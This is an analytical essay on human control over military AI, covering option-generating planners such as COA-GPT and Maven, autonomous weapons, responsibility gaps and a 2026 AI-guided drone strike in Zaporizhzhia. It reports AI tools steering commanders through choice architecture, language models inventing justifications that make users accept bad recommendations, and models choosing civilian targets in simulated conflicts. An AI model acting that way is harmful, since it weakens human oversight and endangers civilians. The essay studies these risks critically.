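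Choice architecture is the way someone selects and arranges choices for another person. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay on human control in war, argues that a system controlling the number and variety of choices can steer people toward ones they would not have made on their own, often without their noticing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the same point about military software, which they say can "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

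French and Lindsay want the AI to generate options that balance legal, ethical and practical limits, and they acknowledge that programmers would have to settle how to weigh a unit's immediate objectives against wider strategy. But they also bar the AI from interpreting the law, and that ban can't be absolute. Software that removes illegal options has to interpret the law, at least roughly, and software that removes nothing might suggest a war crime. A workable version would have lawyers set the filter in advance and let users see what it had removed.

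Machines can also produce too many options. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in DASH 2, an earlier Air Force trial, AI tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all the AI plans would have worked. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Nobody can compare 300 plans in the middle of a battle, so the software has to shorten or rank the list, and the plan at the top becomes a recommendation.

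A soldier with only seconds to act may not have time to compare even two options. French and Lindsay partly allow for this, since they expect people to weigh pros and cons only when time permits. Their proposal therefore suits a headquarters better than a firefight, where the system could do little more than issue reminders.

Even with time to compare options, people may build on the machine's first suggestion instead of thinking for themselves. A lieutenant in DASH 3 told Henley that she was skeptical of the tools at first but came to trust them. She called their plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her trust may have been well placed, but an officer who starts from the machine's plan is less likely to think of something missing from it. The West Point cadets who mostly resisted bad AI advice had given their own answers first. Commanders could do the same by sketching a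 plan before they open the software's list. This would take a few minutes.

### Planning and targeting systems

COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory, looks much like an option generator (Goecks and Waytowich, *COA-GPT*, 2024). A commander enters the mission, the terrain and the forces on each side. A language model, a version of GPT-4, then returns several courses of action within seconds, each with a name, a purpose and a picture of the planned movements. The commander picks one, asks for changes in plain language and approves the final version, which the system simulates to estimate losses and success.

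COA-GPT meets the requirement that a person decide. It can also offer several options, although in the published tests, run in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, its developers prompted it for "a single" course of action each time. Two rounds of human comments raised its average score, and the best version finished 3.4 percent behind a human expert. This supports French and Lindsay's view that such a tool works best as an aid to human planners.

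The system's instructions contain excerpts from military doctrine on ways to attack and defend, but nothing about the law of war, rules of engagement or civilians. This is the only reason the system does not interpret the law for its user. The model can order a unit either to move to a place and fight any enemies on the way or to engage a particular enemy. The resulting plans differ in how to attack, but none includes holding fire.

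The scoring has similar gaps. A plan earns ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that advances across a bridge. It loses ten for each friendly unit that is destroyed or retreats across one. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, compares this to the body counts that American commanders used to measure progress in Vietnam. Gallitelli objects that the score leaves out collateral damage and civilian attitudes. A commander relying on it would not see the moral pros and cons of each plan.

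Whoever buys the software can also influence how dangerous the options are before any commander sees them, because language models differ in how often they choose civilian targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compared models in simulated conflicts. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, though newer models have since replaced both.

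Targeting systems already in use depart further from French and Lindsay's proposal. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licenses for Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that such systems can report likely threats, rank them and suggest which units should engage them. Once a person approves, Maven sends the target information and firing orders to the artillery.

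The person's approval satisfies the rule against machine decisions. But a ranked list of threats labels people and places in the way French objects to, and suggesting the best unit to fire is close to making a single recommendation. Users can, however, design their own displays and workflows, which gives them some control over how the software presents a choice.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example of how the rule against single options could fail under pressure. An analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks for ways to strike it, and the system offers several. Then the target prepares to move. The analyst asks again, this time for ways that use only the forces already on station, and the system returns one revised plan with a larger blast radius. A military lawyer and the commander still weigh the danger to civilians, so people still interpret the law. But they now have only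 one proposal to judge and little time to think of another.

No Pentagon policy on lethal autonomy prevents this. The main one, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or advises people but does not act. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend it to require that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and that a named person be accountable for each engagement in which AI helps choose targets.

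*AI for Military Decision Making*, an April 2025 brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, focuses on the people using the software. It warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept bad recommendations, a danger for any system that lists pros and cons. CSET recommends that commanders decide when and where troops may use these systems, that operators involved in lethal operations pass qualifying exams, and that units renew their certification regularly. It also recommends that each unit have an officer who records the system's flaws and users' mistakes.

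CSET doesn't recommend a minimum number of options, but the record-keeping it recommends could show whether French and Lindsay's rule was working. If officers almost always chose the top-ranked plan, even when it later proved wrong, the other options would be giving them little protection.

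## Why French opposes lethal autonomous weapons

Unlike option generators, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) do not leave the decision to a person. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks they could behave better for that reason, arguing that frightened or enraged soldiers commit crimes that a machine would not. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he cites surveys in which military personnel admitted to caring little about the laws of war. He thinks it unrealistic to expect normal people to obey those laws amid the horror of battle, even with training. A machine feels no rage and has no life to lose, so it could wait for certainty before firing.

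French replies that Arkin is comparing soldiers, who have a record of crimes, with robots that have no record because nobody has built them. This objection was fair in 2022, but it weakens once armies use such weapons and people can study the results. It also counts against any confident claim that future robots would do worse.

French also argues that war crimes are exceptions in regular, well-disciplined units, and that better training could make them rarer. For guidance, she points to Jessica Wolfendale and Matthew Talbert's work on the causes of war crimes and David Livingstone Smith's work on dehumanization. But she gives no figures for how much training helps. She also says that tragic mistakes, including friendly fire, are more common than deliberate crimes. A defender of LAWS could therefore drop the argument about rage and claim only that machines would make fewer mistakes.

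Finally, French replies that people sometimes show restraint that no rule requires, as Colonel Campbell did when he spared the children in the tanks in Somalia. His superiors wanted him to attack and the tanks seemed to be aiming at his troops, so a machine that followed the rules perfectly could have fired. French suggests that something odd about the way the turrets moved may have troubled him before he knew why.

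The story shows that a good commander can notice something the rules leave out. It doesn't show how often such hunches are right, and a commander who hesitates in front of real enemy tanks may lose his crews. A robot could also have waited for the first shot, and an infrared sensor might have shown that the tanks' engines were cold. Campbell's restraint took courage because he was risking his soldiers' lives, but any attacker that waited would have spared the children.

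### Fewer errors can be worse

French says of triage software that the kind of error matters as well as the number, and this also applies to weapons. She asks whether mistaking a child's toy for a gun is worse than mistaking a carton of cigarettes for a bomb.

A system that makes fewer errors can be the worse one to field, as the made-up figures in the table illustrate. Suppose 1,000 people approach a checkpoint, 900 of them civilians and 100 of them fighters.

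| Who decides | Fighters let through | Civilians shot | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Machine | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Same machine on a more cautious setting | 40 | 3 | 43 |

On its first setting, the machine is right 97 percent of the time and the soldiers 95 percent. But the machine shoots four times as many civilians as the soldiers do, which is the error French most wants to avoid.

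Even so, the comparison depends on what the fighters do next. The soldiers let through 35 more fighters than the machine does. If those 35 went on to kill more than 15 civilians, the soldiers' choices would have led to more civilian deaths overall. Defending French's preference for assuming that people are civilians therefore requires some estimate of the harm done by fighters who escape.

The cautious setting is a harder problem for French because the machine makes fewer errors of both kinds than the soldiers do. She could still object if the three dead civilians all belonged to one ethnic group, or if the machine had shot them for reasons no sensible person would accept. Otherwise, her point about kinds of error is no reason to prefer the soldiers, and she needs a different argument for keeping the decision with people.

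### Can a machine apply the laws of war?

French finds one in the work of Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sharkey imagines giving a robot the instruction "If civilian, do not shoot". The robot could follow it only with a clear definition of a civilian, and the laws of war don't supply one that a computer can use. The Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 addition essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. Even with a better definition, Sharkey says, a robot using cameras and heat sensors might detect that something is human but not much else.

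He makes a similar argument about proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sensors don't measure whether suffering is excessive, and there is no agreed way to calculate how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

The argument about definitions is weaker now, because modern AI systems learn categories from examples and can recognize many things that nobody has defined. But a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding his animals, and a better camera won't always show which. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because lawyers and commanders disagree about the right answers. A model could learn to predict what they would usually decide, but that wouldn't show that an army should let it make the decision.

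A finding reported from a September 2025 parliamentary meeting seems to challenge French and Sharkey directly, but it came from testing AI on moral reasoning, not from weapons in use. According to BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, the military ethicist David Whetham told the meeting that his research had found LAWS adhering more closely to British Army values than soldiers did. The meeting's transcript, in APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025), attributes the finding to another witness, Group Captain Andrew Tidmarsh of the Royal Air Force.

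One of Tidmarsh's tests was the Army Intermediate Concept Measure, a set of moral dilemmas from professional military life. Arthur and Walker gave it to 242 officers in *Assessing ethical reasoning among junior British army officers*. The officers generally applied Army values well but were slightly weaker at justifying their choices than at making them. Tidmarsh said that AI was closer to Army values than the officers were, and in some instances almost perfectly aligned. He gave no scores in his testimony and did not name the models.

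The author of a written dilemma has also already picked out the facts that matter, so the person or machine answering it doesn't have to. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticizes tests of language models that rely on such cases. Tidmarsh partly addressed this by showing pictures to AI, and he reported that the AI picked out morally important features better than people did. But people had chosen those features in advance, and no enemy was trying to hide them.

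The results suggest that machines can produce good moral judgments, but they don't show that a weapon would act on those judgments in combat. Tidmarsh wants to keep human control, but he asks whether the person is "in the right part of the loop", since a human check at the wrong point can increase the danger when time is short.

### Who answers for a wrongful death?

French's other main argument concerns responsibility, and it would apply even to a very accurate weapon. A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes a wrongful death and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Suppose careful programmers built a weapon, a commander sent it on a lawful mission, and it killed a family for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Each person involved could truthfully say they had not chosen those deaths.

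French borrows the term "moral vacuum" from the political theorist Elke Schwarz. It arises when a technical process is used to determine that some harm is permissible and nobody takes responsibility for the decision. Schwarz's example is a strike on a person whose pattern of life an algorithm has classified as a terrorist's. That classification is hard or impossible to verify. The law may also be unclear, which is when Schwarz thinks someone most needs to take responsibility.

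French and Lindsay imagine a case in which troops receive a single target from a system that they assume follows the laws of war, and innocent people die. Investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers or the technician on the ground, and perhaps nobody would be held accountable. The crew of the USS Vincennes, by contrast, had to authorize the shot, so French and Lindsay think it reasonable to hold them responsible.

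The philosopher Patrick Lin has argued that a case could be made for treating robots with more autonomy as culpable legal agents. He compares them to "quasi-agents" such as children, whom the law holds less responsible than adults. French and Lindsay see little benefit in this. Punishing a robot would not make anyone feel safer, whereas finding and correcting the fault would. If machines never make the decisions, the law needn't consider their guilt, and the people in charge have a reason to watch them closely.

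Whetham gave evidence on this question, and he doubts that AI changes much. He points out that a military dog can act on its own initiative, but nobody court-martials the dog or automatically blames its breeder. The handler and the commander who deployed it still have to answer for what happened. The comparison works well when someone sends a weapon into a place where it was likely to do harm, but less well when the operator cannot call the weapon back or had no chance to learn how it behaves.

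Patrick Taylor Smith, a contributor to *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023), tries to resolve the responsibility gap through collective responsibility. If many people contributed to a failure that none of them caused alone, they can be responsible for it together. This could justify making an army compensate the victims and withdraw the weapon. It is less useful for French's purpose, because a warrior's code restrains individuals, and a soldier who shares the blame with hundreds of engineers may feel little of it.

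Human approval doesn't automatically settle who is responsible either. If an operator has four seconds to approve a strike and no way to check it, blaming the operator for a mistake may be unfair, but blaming nobody is unsatisfactory. French and Lindsay's argument therefore requires a person with enough time and information to refuse the strike.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (September 2026), Schwarz wrote that a large literature had still not resolved the gap in a way that took moral responsibility seriously. She thinks work on "responsible AI" focuses too much on legal compliance, since an act can be lawful and still wrong. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must treat the people it affects as humans, not data points. On that view, naming an officer to take the blame would not be enough.

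### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians, 19-year-old student Tetiana Bubynets and two men, near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported on August 24 that AI had guided the drone without a human pilot. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station and then choose its exact target, most likely a propane tank. Instead, it crashed into a wall and exploded.

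The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that the drone had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in its group was sending radio signals. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside. It was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code for the kinds of targets it was meant to recognize. Times reporters saw two other drones from the attacks, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

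If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. But *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that experts generally treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Here, people chose the gas station and let the drone choose what to hit there.

A Ukrainian test had apparently given machines more autonomy. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), summarizing a New Scientist report, says a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten drones toward the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that the drones killed two Russian soldiers.

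The Zaporizhzhia strike exposes a weakness in Arkin's case. A robot can be more lawful than a soldier only if its owner wants it to be, and an army that wants to attack gas stations is unlikely to install software that prevents such attacks. Local air defense officials say that Russia was aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at recruitment centers. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime.

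French's point about restraint applies too. A pilot watching through the camera could have seen people running and turned the drone away, but nobody could call this one off. Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, though, so a pilot might not have turned it away.

The strike fits her argument about responsibility less well. People chose the gas station, trained the drone to look for certain objects and launched it with no means of stopping it. Existing theories of responsibility are enough to blame them, even though they didn't intend to hit that wall.

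Kramer reports that some experts would compare the drone with ordinary bombs and shells, which can't see what they will hit, and argue that future weapons should be required to have AI. French's replies to Arkin don't answer this argument, because an artillery shell has none of the judgment of a person like Colonel Campbell. A shell that could turn away from a crowd would be an improvement, but a weapon that searches for its own victims creates a new danger. The answer therefore depends on whether the AI may only cancel an attack or may also choose the target.

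Human control also failed badly in 2026. On February 28, a US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people, most of them children. According to Moffett, a US inquiry found that the school was still marked as part of a neighboring military compound, years after the two had been separated. Officials blamed old data, not the technology. A UN mission found that the attack probably amounted to a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Because people were in charge, though, investigators could look to those whose duty it had been to check the target.

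### If rivals build them anyway

Many governments fear that they would fall behind if they refused autonomous weapons, but French and Lindsay argue that an army should aim "not to do it first, but to do it better". China invented gunpowder in the ninth century, they say, but nobody used it very effectively until the thirteenth. Germany flew the first jet fighters but still lost the Second World War. They concede that new technology sometimes matters a great deal, as radar and the atomic bomb did for the Allies, but they see no reason to copy every weapon a rival develops. They would instead study the weapon's flaws and build defenses against it.

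Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and because their computers were unencrypted, Ukrainian experts could learn what the drones had been trained to attack. Russia's haste gave its enemy useful information, which offers some support for French and Lindsay's argument.

But the drones also show why armies want autonomy: a drone with no radio link has no signal to jam and no pilot for the enemy to hunt, and its computer costs only a few hundred dollars. Ukraine has also tested weapons that choose their own targets, although Small Wars Journal reported in June that Ukraine's rules prohibited fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Advice to wait and do it better is easier for the United States to follow than for a country under daily attack.

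French and Lindsay underestimated small drones, saying that a thrown spear or a trained falcon could bring one down. Tidmarsh cited an estimate by RUSI, a British defense think tank, that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged or destroyed Russian systems in Ukraine. But people piloted many of those drones, so the figure is better evidence for the value of drones than for the value of letting them choose targets.

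The reply also has a gap, because "better" could mean a better autonomous weapon fielded a few years later. French and Lindsay's historical examples support waiting, and only the arguments about judgment and responsibility support refusing autonomous weapons. Those arguments are weaker for some defensive systems. A machine that shoots down uncrewed drones doesn't have to decide which people to kill, though falling debris can still hurt someone.

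A treaty could reduce the disadvantage of refusing autonomous weapons by binding rivals too. In early September 2026, according to Moffett, more than 70 states supported moving forward with negotiations on a ban, ahead of a conference in Geneva that November.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised the same issue inside one country. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic did not refuse all military work. Moffett notes that US forces used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president.

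Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was that current models were not reliable enough, which left open the possibility of using better ones later. French's position is stricter because she wants people to decide who lives and who dies. A company's refusal also has limited effect. According to the Ukrainian account, the Zaporizhzhia drone needed only a cheap computer, which resellers widely offer even though Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia.
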